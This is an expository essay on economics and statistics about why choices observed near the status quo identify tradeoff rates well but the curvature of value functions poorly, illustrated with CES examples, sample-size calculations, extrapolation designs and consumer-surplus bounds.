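# Identifying the curvature of a value function from choices observed near the status quo

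## What choices near the status quo reveal about a value function

A value function ranks allocations of goods by how much a person, household or society prefers them. An allocation specifies an amount of each good, such as food, heating or free time. Economists estimate value functions from what people buy, how much they work and which options they choose in surveys. Engineers who train AI systems estimate them from people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Anyone with such a function can score allocations that nobody has chosen yet and pick the highest-scoring one.

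The data mostly come from near the status quo, meaning the allocation people have when they choose. A household that buys slightly more food and slightly less heating when prices shift reveals the rate at which it will trade one for the other today, but much less about how that rate would change if food became very plentiful and heating very scarce. The curvature of the value function is how fast that rate changes. Functions with quite different curvatures can fit the same everyday choices and still lead to very different allocations when applied far from the data. Statisticians call a feature of a function identified if unlimited data of a given kind, under stated assumptions, would fix it uniquely. Curvature is difficult to estimate partly because of identification and partly because of precision.

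### Rankings, and the numbers attached to them

A household has two goods, food (x) and heating (y), measured so that it now has one unit of each. An indifference curve joins allocations the household likes equally well. Hicks, in *Value and Capital*, describes these curves as the contour lines of a surface whose height is utility. A reader can follow the contours without knowing their heights.

Choices reveal the contours of a value function and their order, but not the value on each contour. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, credit this result to the economist Vilfredo Pareto. They point out that successively better positions could be numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, and behaviour would be the same either way. Similarly, the functions √(xy), xy and log(xy) rank every pair of allocations identically, but as the household goes from (1,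 1) to (2, 2) to (3, 3), the first rises in equal steps, the second in growing steps and the third in shrinking ones. Choices between sure allocations therefore cannot show whether value rises more slowly as the household gets more of everything.

Relabelling the value levels with any increasing function doesn't change the rate of exchange between the goods. The marginal rate of substitution, or MRS, is how much heating the household would give up, per unit of food, for a little more food at a given allocation. It equals the marginal value of food (the extra value from a little more of it) divided by the marginal value of heating. Relabelling multiplies both marginal values by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. On the diagram, the MRS is the steepness of the indifference curve, which stays the same because relabelling a contour doesn't move it.

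Other familiar notions fail this test. Edgeworth and Pareto had called two goods complementary if more of one raises the marginal value of the other. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part II*, show that the sign of this effect depends on the numbers used to represent the ranking. For example, xy, log(xy) and −1/(xy) all rank combinations of heating x and food y the same way, but more heating raises the marginal value of food under the first, leaves it unchanged under the second, and lowers it under the third.

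The curvature that matters for trading off goods is therefore the bend of the indifference curve, which stays the same however utility is relabelled. For a single good, curvature usually means how fast marginal utility falls as the amount grows. This too can be defined in terms of choices if there is a second good, such as money, whose marginal utility is constant. The MRS between the good and money then equals the good's marginal utility in money units. Hicks notes that Alfred Marshall's theory of demand assumed a constant marginal utility of money, and that this assumption removes the difference between diminishing marginal utility and a diminishing MRS.

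Gambles, and even the noise in people's choices, can carry information about the utility numbers as well as the ranking of options. But *Recovering utility* (2023) shows that even when theory allows only one utility function for a given set of preferences, up to harmless rescaling, one can construct a sequence of utilities that fit larger and larger finite datasets and never approach the one that generated the choices. A suitable monotonicity condition (roughly, that more is better) rules this out.

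The ranking itself is easier to recover, provided the data reach far enough. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, prove that as pairwise choices accumulate, any preferences that fit them converge to the true ones. Their main condition is that whenever a person likes one option at least as well as another, there is a nearby pair for which the preference is strict. The comparisons must also keep filling in the whole space of options as they accumulate. Hicks and Allen had already stated, for two goods, that someone who knows the slopes of the indifference curves everywhere within a region can reconstruct the indifference map for that region. Those slopes guarantee nothing about the map outside it.

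### Measuring the bend

Economists usually assume that the MRS diminishes, so that as a household gains food and loses heating, it will give up less heating for each additional unit of food. The indifference curves then bow towards the origin. Hicks has a good argument for this at the points people actually choose. If the MRS were rising there, a larger swap at the going prices would leave the person better off, and they would not have stopped. He acknowledges that he has no observations between these points, and assumes the MRS diminishes there too because that is the simplest possibility. This is an early and unusually candid example of a shape restriction, an assumption about a function's form that is not derived from the data.

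Requiring indifference curves to slope down and bow inwards is a weak restriction, because such curves can be anything from nearly straight lines, for goods that replace each other almost perfectly, to right angles, for goods that are useful only in fixed proportions. Hicks and Allen observed that once economists spoke of a changing marginal rate of substitution (MRS) instead of diminishing marginal utility, it became useful to ask how rapidly the MRS changes.

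The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures the curvature of an indifference curve as the percentage change in the ratio of the two goods that goes with a one percent change in the MRS along the curve. If σ is 2, the household's mix has to shift by two percent before its MRS moves by one percent, whereas a shift of half a percent is enough if σ is 0.5. A higher σ therefore means lower curvature, and σ is infinite for perfect substitutes and zero for fixed proportions. According to David Stern's *Elasticities of Substitution and Complementarity* (2008), Hicks introduced the concept in 1932 to work out how the shares of income going to different factors of production respond when the proportions of those factors change.

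σ captures how fast the MRS changes in percentage terms, which is what matters for choosing an allocation. This differs from geometric curvature. De La Grandville (1997), in *Curvature and the Elasticity of Substitution*, argues that there is no direct or inverse relationship between σ and curvature in the strict mathematical sense. *The Allen–Uzawa elasticity of substitution for nonhomogeneous production functions* (2018) gives one reason: geometric curvature depends on the units of each good, and σ does not. Counting food in grams instead of kilograms changes the curve's geometric curvature but not the household's willingness to trade. Even with fixed units, geometric curvature varies a great deal along a curve such as xy = 1, while σ is 1 throughout.

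### Four functions with the same tradeoff today

The standard family for experiments with σ is the CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. Bergstrom (2015), in *Lecture Notes on Elasticity of Substitution*, traces it to a 1961 paper by Arrow, Chenery, Minhas and Solow on production. With equal weights on two goods it is

V(x, y) = (½x^ρ + ½y^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

The MRS takes two lines. The outer power 1/ρ multiplies both marginal values by the same factor, so it drops out of the ratio. Inside the bracket, the marginal value of food is ½ρx^(ρ−1) and that of heating is ½ρy^(ρ−1). Dividing one by the other gives (x/y)^(ρ−1), and since ρ − 1 = −1/σ,

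MRS = (x/y)^(−1/σ).

CES functions are generalized averages, and four members of the family are familiar. With σ = 0.5 the function is the harmonic mean, 2xy/(x + y). With σ = 1, the limit as ρ goes to zero, it is the geometric mean, √(xy). With σ = 2 it is the square of the average of √x and √y. With σ infinite it is the ordinary average, ½x + ½y, which is a weighted sum. *Scalarization via utility functions in multi-objective optimization* (2024) describes the same family for designers who must combine several objectives into one score, and it also treats the weighted sum as the case of perfect substitution. A designer who adds up weighted objectives has therefore chosen zero curvature, perhaps without realizing it.

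At the status quo x/y is 1, and 1 to any power is 1, so the MRS is exactly 1 under all four functions. When the household has ten percent more food relative to heating, the MRS is 0.83 for σ = 0.5, 0.91 for σ = 1, 0.95 for σ = 2 and still 1 for the weighted sum. Because these values differ, perfect data from slightly off the status quo would identify one member of the family. How many noisy choices that would take is a separate statistical question.

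The match at (1, 1) doesn't depend on the weights being equal. Bergstrom writes the logarithm of the MRS as a straight line in the logarithm of x/y, with slope −1/σ and a height that depends only on the ratio of the weights. If the household would give up three units of heating for one of food at the status quo, weights in the ratio three to one would reproduce that rate for every σ. The rate at the status quo therefore determines the line's height but not its slope.

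Under all four functions, about 0.01 units of extra food make up for a one percent loss of heating. For a loss of half the heating, the extra food needed is 0.5 units under the weighted sum, 0.67 with σ = 2, and a whole unit with σ = 1. With σ = 0.5 no amount of food is enough, because the harmonic mean of 0.5 and any number, however large, stays below 1. Stern states the general rule for inputs to production, and it carries over to goods. When σ exceeds 1, the curves meet the axes and neither good is essential. Whether a household can do without heating altogether thus depends on curvature, and that situation is very far from everyday choices.

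### Food at a tenth of its price

Suppose both goods used to cost 1 per unit, and food now drops to 0.1. Give the household a budget of 1.1, so that it can still just afford the allocation it had:

0.1x + y = 1.1.

An optimizer (any person, institution or machine that picks the feasible allocation scoring highest on a given value function) now chooses for the household. If the best allocation contains some of both goods, the MRS there must equal the price ratio, which is 0.1. Otherwise a further swap at market prices would raise the score. So

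(x/y)^(−1/σ) = 0.1, which gives x/y = 10^σ.

The elasticity is now in the exponent, so the best ratio of food to heating is about 3.2 for σ = 0.5, 10 for σ = 1 and 100 for σ = 2. If r is this ratio, substituting x = ry into the budget gives y = 1.1/(1 + 0.1r), which determines the full allocation. The weighted sum needs separate treatment because its MRS is 1 everywhere and never falls to 0.1. Each unit of heating given up buys ten units of food at every point along the budget line, so the score keeps rising until the optimizer has given up all heating and bought 11 units of food.

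Suppose the true σ is 0.5. The last column below gives the true value, 2xy/(x + y), of what the optimizer buys when it maximizes each of the four functions. The status quo has a true value of 1.

| Function acted on | MRS at x/y = 1 | MRS at x/y = 1.1 | Best x/y | Food, heating bought | Score on the function acted on | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 (harmonic mean) | 1 | 0.83 | 3.2 | 2.64, 0.84 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
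| σ = 1 (geometric mean) | 1 | 0.91 | 10 | 5.50, 0.55 | 1.74 | 1.00 |
| σ = 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 100 | 10.00, 0.10 | 3.03 | 0.20 |
| σ infinite (weighted sum) | 1 | 1 | no heating | 11.00, 0 | 5.50 | 0 |

A large fall in the price of food should make the household much better off, and with the right function it gains 27 percent. With σ = 1 it undergoes large changes but ends up exactly as well off as before. With σ = 2 it loses four fifths of its value, and with the weighted sum it loses everything.

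The two right-hand columns show that as the optimizer assumes less curvature, its expected score rises and the household's actual outcome gets worse. An optimizer that used only its own scores would not detect this, and would rank the weighted sum's result highest of the four.

Straight indifference curves generally produce corners like the one in the last row. *Rethinking the Choice Behavior of Sugar Metabolism in Bacteria* (2026) describes a model in which a cell divides its enzyme production between two sugars. With straight curves, the cell puts all of its production into one enzyme or the other, depending on whether the indifference curve or the resource constraint is steeper. Similarly, the household would spend its whole budget on food if the food price fell to just 0.99.

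The numbers above are deliberately extreme, since a tenfold price change is large and the true σ is low. But the effect also appears in applied models. *A Comparison of the Performance of Flexible Functional Forms* describes a 1981 exercise in which Reister and Edmonds took a simple model of market equilibrium and replaced its CES function with a translog, which is quadratic in the logarithms of the quantities or prices. They found that the two versions behaved substantially differently away from the benchmark, the point to which modellers fit such a model.

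The CES family makes the problem look somewhat easier than it is. Within it, σ is the same at every allocation, so learning σ near (1, 1) is enough to know it everywhere. But the household's everyday choices provide no evidence that σ is constant. A value function could have σ = 2 for all mixes near the status quo and σ = 0.5 once heating gets scarce, and the choices near the status quo would be the same as if σ were 2 everywhere.

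### Whether to move, and how far

All four functions correctly imply that the household should buy more food. At the status quo, it would give up one unit of heating for one of food, and it can now get a unit of food for only a tenth of a unit of heating. Comparing the MRS with the price ratio is enough to show that a small step towards food is an improvement. If the household gives up 0.01 units of heating and buys 0.1 units of food, the scores at (1.1, 0.99) are 1.042, 1.044, 1.044 and 1.045, from the lowest σ to the highest. Someone who assumed entirely the wrong curvature would therefore still make the right choice and predict its benefit closely.

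Each further swap gains the household less as the MRS falls from 1 towards 0.1, and it should stop when the MRS reaches 0.1. With σ = 0.5, that happens at 2.64 units of food. Going further is still better than staying at the status quo up to 5.5 units, but worse beyond that. Both quantities depend on the curvature, so they can't be worked out from the MRS at the status quo.

Economists who study tax reform have long separated the choice of a reform's direction from the choice of its size. Ahmad and Stern (1984), in *The Theory of Reform and Indian Indirect Taxes*, asked which small changes to India's taxes on goods would raise welfare without lowering revenue. For each good, they calculated the welfare cost of raising one more rupee by taxing it. If the cost is higher for one good than for another, shifting a little taxation from the first to the second is an improvement. The calculation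 requires each household's purchases, the existing taxes, the response of total demand to prices (which affects revenue) and a judgment about how much weight each household deserves. It doesn't require households' utility functions, because a household's monetary loss from a small price rise is the amount it was buying times the rise. Ahmad and Stern acknowledge that their method "says nothing about the size of the reform". A large reform would require estimates of demand and utility functions for each household.

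Kleven (2020), in *Sufficient Statistics Revisited*, draws much the same distinction for a newer method, which evaluates policies from a few measured elasticities (here, percentage responses of purchases or earnings to taxes) without estimating a full model of preferences. The levels of the elasticities are enough to evaluate a small reform, but approximating the welfare effect of a large one also requires knowing how much the reform changes the elasticities. Kleven doubts that economists will agree on those changes, since they already struggle to agree on the levels. The simplest solution is to assume preferences under which the elasticities are constant, and in Kleven's view existing studies of sizeable reforms have been making that assumption implicitly.

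## Why local data estimate tradeoff rates well and curvature badly

Kleven doubts that economists could agree on how elasticities change when they already struggle to agree on their levels, and this doubt has a statistical basis. An analyst can estimate the rate at which a household trades food for heating by averaging many noisy measurements. To estimate how that rate changes with the mix of food and heating, the analyst needs averages from two different mixes and has to divide the difference between the averages by the distance between the mixes. If that distance is small, the division magnifies every error in the averages.

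### The level and the slope of a line

With z for log(x/y), the log of the ratio of food to heating, Bergstrom's straight line for the CES function is

log MRS = a − z/σ.

The level a is the log of today's tradeoff rate, and the slope 1/σ measures the curvature. Suppose an analyst can measure the household's MRS n times, at any mixes with z between −δ and δ, and each measured log MRS has an independent random error with standard deviation s. The slope estimate is most precise when half the measurements are taken at each end of the range.

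Write A₊ for the average log MRS at z = δ and A₋ for the average at z = −δ. Each of them averages n/2 measurements and so has variance 2s²/n. The level is halfway between the two averages, and the slope is their difference divided by the distance 2δ:

a = (A₊ + A₋)/2, with variance (4s²/n)/4 = s²/n

1/σ = (A₋ − A₊)/(2δ), with variance (4s²/n)/(4δ²) = s²/(nδ²)

The width of the range doesn't affect the level's variance at all. It enters the slope's variance squared, and in the denominator.

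If s = 0.5, a single measurement of the MRS is easily 50 percent off. A standard error of 0.1 for the level then takes 25 measurements. The same standard error for the slope takes 10,000 measurements if δ = 0.05 (x/y between 0.95 and 1.05), but only 100 if δ = 0.5 (x/y between 0.61 and 1.65). Spreading the measurements evenly over the range triples the number needed for the slope, because the average squared distance from the middle is then δ²/3. Estimating the slope from everyday behaviour probably takes even more measurements, since most of that behaviour bunches around the middle.

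Someone who stopped at 25 measurements with δ = 0.05 would know today's tradeoff rate to within about 20 percent, but the standard error on 1/σ would be 2. The four functions in the household example have values of 1/σ between 0 and 2, so they couldn't use this estimate to tell any of the functions apart.

Even a standard error of 0.1 for 1/σ leaves σ imprecise. If the true σ is 2, the usual 95 percent interval for 1/σ runs from about 0.3 to 0.7, which puts σ between 1.4 and 3.3. Over that interval, the best ratio of food to heating in the household example, 10^σ, ranges from 27 to more than 2,000. With a standard error of 0.5, the interval for 1/σ includes zero, so σ has no upper limit and the data are compatible with perfect substitutes.

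More data reduce random error but not systematic error. Suppose the measured log MRS is 0.02 too high at the food-rich end and correct at the other, perhaps because of how a survey words its questions. With δ = 0.05, this lowers the estimate of 1/σ by 0.02/0.1 = 0.2, so a true σ of 2 is estimated as 3.3 however many people answer. With δ = 0.5, the same error raises the estimate of σ from 2 to about 2.1.

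Errors in recording the mix are worse in one respect, because they bias the fitted slope in a known direction. If the recorded z contains random error as large as δ, the fitted slope is half its true size, and a household with σ = 0.5 appears to have σ = 1. In the household example, that mistake eliminated the entire gain from cheap food. Differences between people can also distort the slope if those who hold more food like it more.

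The log MRS may not be a straight line over a wide range, in which case the fitted slope is an average that might not match the slope in the middle or at the ends. But with enough measurements, an analyst with a wide range can at least see the bend.

### Choosing between two options

Many datasets contain no measured tradeoff rates, only records of which of two options somebody picked. The scaling is harsher here. Let w be the weight on food in a CES function and suppose it is close to one half. A Taylor expansion around the status quo gives

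log V ≈ w log x + (1 − w) log y + (1 − 1/σ) z²/8.

The two terms in w are the first-order part, and w determines today's MRS, w/(1 − w). Curvature appears only in the last term. For options within about δ of the status quo, the first-order part of a difference in log V is of order δ and the curvature part is of order δ². Shrinking the range tenfold therefore makes the first-order part ten times smaller and the curvature part a hundred times smaller.

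Now add noise. Let D be the difference in log V between options A and B, and let the household pick A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−D/τ)), where τ measures how erratic its choices are. With τ = 0.05, it picks an option worth five percent more about 73 percent of the time. Near even odds, a parameter that changes D by c per unit changes the choice probability by c/(4τ) per unit. The observed share of A choices has a standard error of 1/(2√n), so the parameter's standard error is

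2τ/(c√n).

To estimate today's tradeoff rate, a good pair has a food-rich option at z = δ and a heating-rich one at z = −δ. A unit change in the log MRS then moves D by δ/2. To estimate curvature, a good pair has a balanced option at z = 0 and a lopsided one at z = δ or −δ, and a unit change in 1/σ moves D by δ²/8. If τ is treated as known, a standard error of 0.1 again requires 4/δ² choices for the log MRS and 64/δ⁴ for 1/σ.

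| Range | Choices needed for log MRS | Choices needed for 1/σ |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.5 | 16 | about 1,000 |
| δ = 0.05 | 1,600 | about 10 million |

The choice probabilities also depend much less on σ when the bundles are close together. With δ = 0.5, the household might choose between one unit of each good and a bundle of 1.28 food and 0.78 heating. It picks the unequal bundle 35 percent of the time if σ is 0.5 and 58 percent of the time if σ is 2, so a few dozen choices would start to distinguish the two values of σ. With δ = 0.05, the unequal bundle has 1.025 food and 0.975 heating, and the household picks it 49.8 percent of the time if σ is 0.5 and 50.1 percent of the time if σ is 2.

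These exponents assume that choices are equally erratic however close together the options are, but people may compare similar options more carefully. If τ shrank in proportion to δ, the sample needed to estimate the tradeoff rate would no longer depend on the range, and the sample needed for curvature would grow as 1/δ², as it did with measured rates. In both cases, the ratio of the curvature sample to the rate sample grows as 1/δ² as the range narrows.

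The pair of bundles in the last example is useful because both lie on the curve xy = 1, which is the household's indifference curve if σ is 1. Had the lopsided bundle also been 30 percent larger, with 1.67 food and 1.01 heating, the household would have picked it 99.0 percent of the time with σ = 0.5 and 99.6 percent of the time with σ = 2. Telling those two values of σ apart would then take roughly forty times as many choices, because the difference in size determines almost every choice and curvature has little effect.

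Another reason to stay near one indifference curve is that an error about today's tradeoff rate can look like curvature when the first-order parts of two options don't cancel. For a balanced bundle against a food-rich one at δ = 0.05, a ten percent error in the MRS shifts the comparison more than twice as much as changing σ from 0.5 to 2 does. At δ = 0.5, the error shifts it only about a quarter as much as that change in σ. The analyst can guard against this by using food-rich and heating-rich bundles equally often, so that the error pushes in opposite directions and cancels.

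The most informative pairs of options for estimating curvature lie close to one indifference curve and far apart along it. To construct them, the analyst has to know roughly where the curve runs, which requires first estimating the tradeoff rate. That estimate is easy to get, but choices made near the status quo seldom involve options far apart along the curve.

### Predicting the rate outside the observed range

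An optimizer needs the MRS at the allocation it is considering, which may be well outside the range of the data. If the log MRS is known to be linear, the analyst can extend the line. If it might curve, the prediction is much less precise, by an amount that can be calculated exactly.

Measure z in units of δ, so that the observed range runs from −1 to 1, and suppose the log MRS is a polynomial of degree k in z. Its values at k + 1 different points determine it completely. The analyst can therefore take repeated measurements at k + 1 points, average them at each point, and draw the one polynomial of degree k through the averages. Broniatowski and Celant (2014), in *Some overview on unbiased interpolation and extrapolation designs*, set out the algebra. The prediction at a distant point is a weighted sum of the averages, in which the weights depend only on where the points lie. If the weights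 are ℓ₀, ℓ₁, …, ℓₖ and the analyst takes nᵢ measurements at point i, the prediction has variance

s² (ℓ₀²/n₀ + ℓ₁²/n₁ + … + ℓₖ²/nₖ).

For a fixed total of n measurements, the variance is smallest when each nᵢ is proportional to |ℓᵢ|, the absolute value of its weight. It then equals (s²/n)(|ℓ₀| + |ℓ₁| + … + |ℓₖ|)².

A quadratic fitted through points at −1, 0 and 1 shows how large the weights can get. Its prediction at z = 10 is 45 times the average at −1, minus 99 times the average at 0, plus 55 times the average at 1. An error of 0.01 in the middle average therefore moves the prediction by almost a full unit of log MRS, which is a factor of 2.7 in the tradeoff rate.

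It remains to choose the points. Hoel and Levine solved this in 1964, and Bos, Levenberg and Ortega-Cerdà (2019), in *Optimal Polynomial Prediction Measures and Extremal Polynomial Growth*, restate the answer. The best points are cos(iπ/k) for i from 0 to k, whichever distant point the analyst wants to predict, and the variance of the prediction at z₀ is

(s²/n) · Tₖ(z₀)².

Here Tₖ is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree k. The first three are T₁ = z, T₂ = 2z² − 1 and T₃ = 4z³ − 3z. They all stay between −1 and 1 inside the range and grow very fast outside it. The table applies the formula with s = 0.5. The first row is for a constant MRS, which is the weighted sum, and the second row is for the CES family.

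| Form assumed for log MRS | Variance factor at z₀ = 2 | Variance factor at z₀ = 10 | Measurements for a standard error of 0.1 at z₀ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 25 |
| Line | 4 | 100 | 2,500 |
| Quadratic | 49 | 39,601 | about 990,000 |
| Cubic | 676 | 15,760,900 | about 394 million |

Ten half-ranges is a realistic distance. If δ is 0.05, it corresponds to a mix of 1.65 to 1. If δ is 0.5, it corresponds to about 148 to 1. The optimizer that assumed σ was 2 covered most of that distance when it bought 100 units of food for each unit of heating.

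These are also the best possible designs, with every measurement placed to make one prediction as accurate as possible. Data from the choices people happen to make will predict less accurately.

Bos and his co-authors prove that the variance factor of the best design equals the square of the largest value at z₀ that a polynomial of degree k can take while staying between −1 and 1 inside the range. Such a polynomial represents an error that is barely detectable in the data. For example, a cubic that stays within 0.01 of zero inside the range can reach 39.7 at z₀ = 10. Adding it to the true log MRS would change the measurements by at most about one percent but make the prediction at z₀ meaningless. The result also holds for functions of several variables, so it applies when there is more than one ratio.

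*On a Theorem of Hoel and Levine on Extrapolation Designs* (Kiefer and Wolfowitz, 1965) extends Hoel and Levine's choice of points from polynomial regressions to regressions built from other Chebyshev systems. These are families of functions that resemble polynomials in how often their combinations can cross zero.

In the table, the assumed form matters far more than the sample size. An analyst who assumes a constant MRS needs 25 measurements and will report a small standard error at any distance. That precision comes from the assumption, and the standard error doesn't account for the possibility that the assumption is wrong. Broniatowski and Celant call knowledge of the polynomial's degree "an important and strong assumption".

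### When no sample is large enough

At ten half-ranges from the center of the data, each additional polynomial degree multiplies the variance of the prediction by about 400. For any fixed degree, a large enough sample still gives an accurate prediction, so the distant MRS is identified, even if only weakly. If the degree has no limit, no sample is large enough to ensure an accurate prediction.

Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, distinguishes statistical problems, which come from having a finite sample and shrink as it grows, from identification problems, which would remain even with an unlimited sample. Manski regards identification as the core problem of the social sciences, because larger samples make existing inferences more precise but don't allow new kinds of inference.

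His opening example is extrapolation. Suppose a researcher wants the average of some outcome at a value x₀ of another variable, and the data contain nothing within some distance of x₀. Unlimited data would reveal the joint distribution of the two variables, but changing the average at x₀ would not change that distribution, so the data are compatible with any average there.

Continuity alone doesn't let us infer a function's value at an unobserved point x₀. As Manski explains, it guarantees that the outcome at x₀ is close to the outcome at the nearest observed point if x₀ is close enough to that point, but it doesn't specify how close is close enough. Extrapolating to x₀ requires a restriction on the function as a whole, such as a linear model or a limit on how steep the function may get. A limit on steepness gives a range of possible values instead of a single one, which is how shape restrictions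 can help with demand curves.

Suppose the household that has σ = 2 near the status quo and σ = 0.5 once heating gets scarce changes at z = 0.5, the edge of the observed range. If the price of food falls to a tenth of its original level, this household should buy 4.6 units of food per unit of heating, but an analyst who assumed σ = 2 throughout would recommend 100. The example doesn't depend on the kink at z = 0.5, because one can smooth it just outside the observed range, giving a function that has derivatives of every order and still fits the data perfectly.

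In this example local curvature is identified. With enough measurements between −0.5 and 0.5, an analyst would learn that σ is 2 in that range, but not whether it is 2 elsewhere. If the analyst assumes a CES function, so that σ is the same everywhere, then σ is weakly identified and a larger sample or a wider range can solve the problem. Without that assumption, a larger sample from the same range improves the estimate only within that range.

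The second situation is easy to mistake for the first because software will print a standard error in both. Manski notes that tests can detect a model's failure where there are data, but that failure elsewhere is "inherently not detectable". On his account, researchers whose models agree within the data but differ outside it can either argue about which model is more plausible or collect new data where the models disagree.

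### What the recovery theorems require

Chambers, Echenique and Lambert prove, without assuming a CES function or any other formula, that preferences fitting more and more pairwise choices converge to the true ones. This is consistent with local data estimating curvature badly, because convergence depends on which choices the person faces.

For error-free choices, the options must fill in the whole choice space, and the experimenter must eventually ask about every pair of options used. The theorem for noisy choices similarly requires the experimenter to draw options at random from a distribution that gives every region of the space some chance of being sampled. Beyond that, the person only has to be more likely to pick the better option than the worse one, and the experimenter doesn't need to know how the errors arise. The estimate is the preference, within the class under consideration,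 that contradicts the fewest observed choices.

Data from near the status quo fail the coverage condition. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017), an earlier version of the work, says that if preferences behave very differently outside the set of sampled options, there is no hope of a good approximation over the whole space. It allows exceptions when theory narrows the possibilities, as with homothetic preferences, under which the MRS depends only on the ratio of the goods. A single indifference curve then determines all the others, so the experimenter can sample a smaller set, but must still cover that set densely.

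Because the CES household is homothetic, what its choices reveal at x/y = 1.05 also applies to richer and poorer households with the same mix, but homotheticity doesn't link those choices to preferences at x/y = 100.

Direct comparisons do have an advantage over purchases. *Preference Identification* cites an example by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley of two different preferences with the same marginal rate of substitution (MRS) at all the sampled points. Demand data reveal the MRS at the bundles people choose, so they can't distinguish the two preferences, but pairwise choices can because they also rank points that are some distance apart.

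Covering the space isn't quite enough. Suppose options are numbers from 0 to 1, a person always prefers more, and the experiment never includes exactly 0. An alternative preference could have a utility that is 1 at option 0, falls steeply to 0 at option 1/k, and then climbs back to 1. For any finite experiment, this preference fits every choice if k is large enough, because all the options tested then lie on the rising part. As k grows, these alternatives converge to a preference that ranks 0 as highly as any other option. If the options were levels of heating, the data would be compatible with a household valuing no heating as much as plenty.

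*Preference Identification* includes a more extreme example, in which preferences fit every observed choice yet converge to indifference between all options. Restricting the class of preferences in advance solves both problems. Assuming that more is better rules out the rival with the dip. In an application to consumption over time, Chambers and Echenique instead keep marginal utility between two positive bounds.

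The theorems also apply to a small region around the status quo, treated as the entire choice space. Researchers can then sample densely, and the estimates converge to the true preferences within the region, including their curvature. But when the region is small, estimates can be close to the true preferences and still far off on curvature. At δ = 0.05, the indifference curves through the status quo for σ = 0.5 and σ = 2 lie within 0.05 percent of each other, so an estimated ranking could be accurate to a tenth of a percent everywhere in the region and still be wrong about σ by a factor of four.

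Published convergence rates reflect this difficulty to differing degrees. In Chambers and Echenique, the sample needed grows as 1/r², where r depends on the gap between how often the right preference and a wrong one agree with the person's choices. With options this close together, r is tiny. *Recovering utility* gives more explicit bounds, but assumes that the person picks the better option with at least some fixed probability above one half, however small the difference in value. That assumption excludes the choices with odds of 49.8 to 50.2 that made curvature so hard to estimate above.

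Even so, its error bounds shrink slowly as choices are added. In one of the two settings it analyses, which limits how steep utility can be, halving the guaranteed error takes 16 times as many choices with two goods and about a million times as many with ten. These are worst-case guarantees, so actual estimates may improve faster.

Even when the estimated ranking is correct and theory allows only one utility function, the estimated utility numbers can be wrong. *Recovering utility* gives an example that divides the true utility v by k and adds a constant chosen to keep the overall size of the function at 1. For every k, the resulting function ranks all gambles exactly as v does, so it fits any dataset perfectly. But as k increases, the differences in utility between outcomes shrink towards zero, and the sequence converges to a flat function, which represents indifference between everything.

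Each function in that sequence is valid, but an analyst who picks a new, equally valid utility function each time the dataset grows has no assurance that the picks will converge to the right one. *Preference Identification* reaches a similar conclusion for utility in general. Under its conditions, every sequence of fitted preferences converges to the true preference, but only some of the matching sequences of utility functions converge to the true utility function.

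*Recovering utility* solves this problem for gambles over money by fixing the utility of the lowest payoff at 0 and that of the highest at 1, and by requiring that more money never be worse. Under these conditions, whenever preferences converge, so do the utility functions that represent them and the risk attitudes those functions express. This result assumes that preferences converge, so an analyst who wants to know the utility of extreme outcomes still needs choices that involve them.

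## Demand curves between and beyond observed prices

Economists' data usually consist of sales at a few similar prices. They seldom observe what people do when a good becomes ten times as expensive or disappears from the shops. But they still have to estimate how much buyers lose from a tax, a tariff or a shortage, which depends on how much buyers value units they have never had to give up.

### The area under the curve

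A demand curve gives the quantity that buyers purchase at each price. It also shows their marginal willingness to pay, which is the most they would give for one more unit at each quantity. For example, if a household buys ten litres of milk a week at a price of 1 and nine litres at 1.10, the tenth litre is worth between 1 and 1.10 to it. Marginal willingness to pay is the marginal rate of substitution between the good and money, so if the marginal utility of money is constant, the curve shows how fast the good's marginal utility falls.

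Buyers pay the same price for every unit, so they gain on all the units they value at more than the price. Economists call the total gain consumer surplus. When the price rises from p₀ to p₁, buyers lose

∫ D(p) dp, taken from p₀ to p₁,

where D(p) is the quantity they buy at price p. To see why, imagine raising the price a cent at a time. Each further cent costs buyers one cent on every unit they still purchase, so the calculation needs the quantity at every price along the way. Losing the good altogether is like a price rise that continues until nobody buys. The price at which that happens is the choke price, and some demand curves don't have one.

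The demand curves q = 2 − p, q = e^(1−p) and q = 1/p all have a quantity of 1 and a slope of −1 at p = 1. The table gives the buyers' loss as the price rises from 1.

| Price rises from 1 to | q = 2 − p | q = e^(1−p) | q = 1/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.393 | 0.405 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.632 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 2.303 |
| Good disappears | 0.5 | 1 | no limit |

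Any of the three demand curves gives a usable estimate of the cost of a ten percent tax, but they put the total value of the good at half a unit of money, one unit and an infinite amount, respectively.

Written as willingness to pay at each quantity, the three curves are 2 − q, 1 − log q and 1/q. At q = 1 they have the same slope, −1, as well as the same tradeoff rate. An analyst who knew both the MRS and the curvature at the status quo exactly still couldn't choose between them, because they differ in how curvature changes as the good gets scarce. As quantity falls to zero, willingness to pay rises to 2 on the straight line and without limit on the other two, but the area under the curve is infinite only for 1/q. At a price of 1.1, sales would be 0.900, 0.905 and 0.909, so even an experiment that raised the price by ten percent would need very precise data to separate the curves.

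### Limits on shape, and the bounds they produce

Kang and Vasserman (2025), in *Robustness Measures for Welfare Analysis*, ask what an analyst can conclude without choosing one curve. In their basic setting, the analyst observes the price and quantity before a policy change and again after it, and nothing in between. They assume that income effects are negligible, so that the area under the demand curve measures the loss. (Where income effects matter, the method works with demand curves that hold buyers' utility fixed.)

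Suppose a tax raises the price from 1 to 2 and sales fall from 1 to 0.5. The tax raises 0.5 in revenue. If we know only that demand slopes down, the quantity at each price in between is at least 0.5 and at most 1, so buyers lose between 0.5 and 1. Hal Varian derived these "box" bounds in 1985. *Robust Bounds for Welfare Analysis* (Kang and Vasserman, 2022) points out that the loss reaches either bound only if buyers ignore price changes everywhere in the range except at a single price, where they all react.

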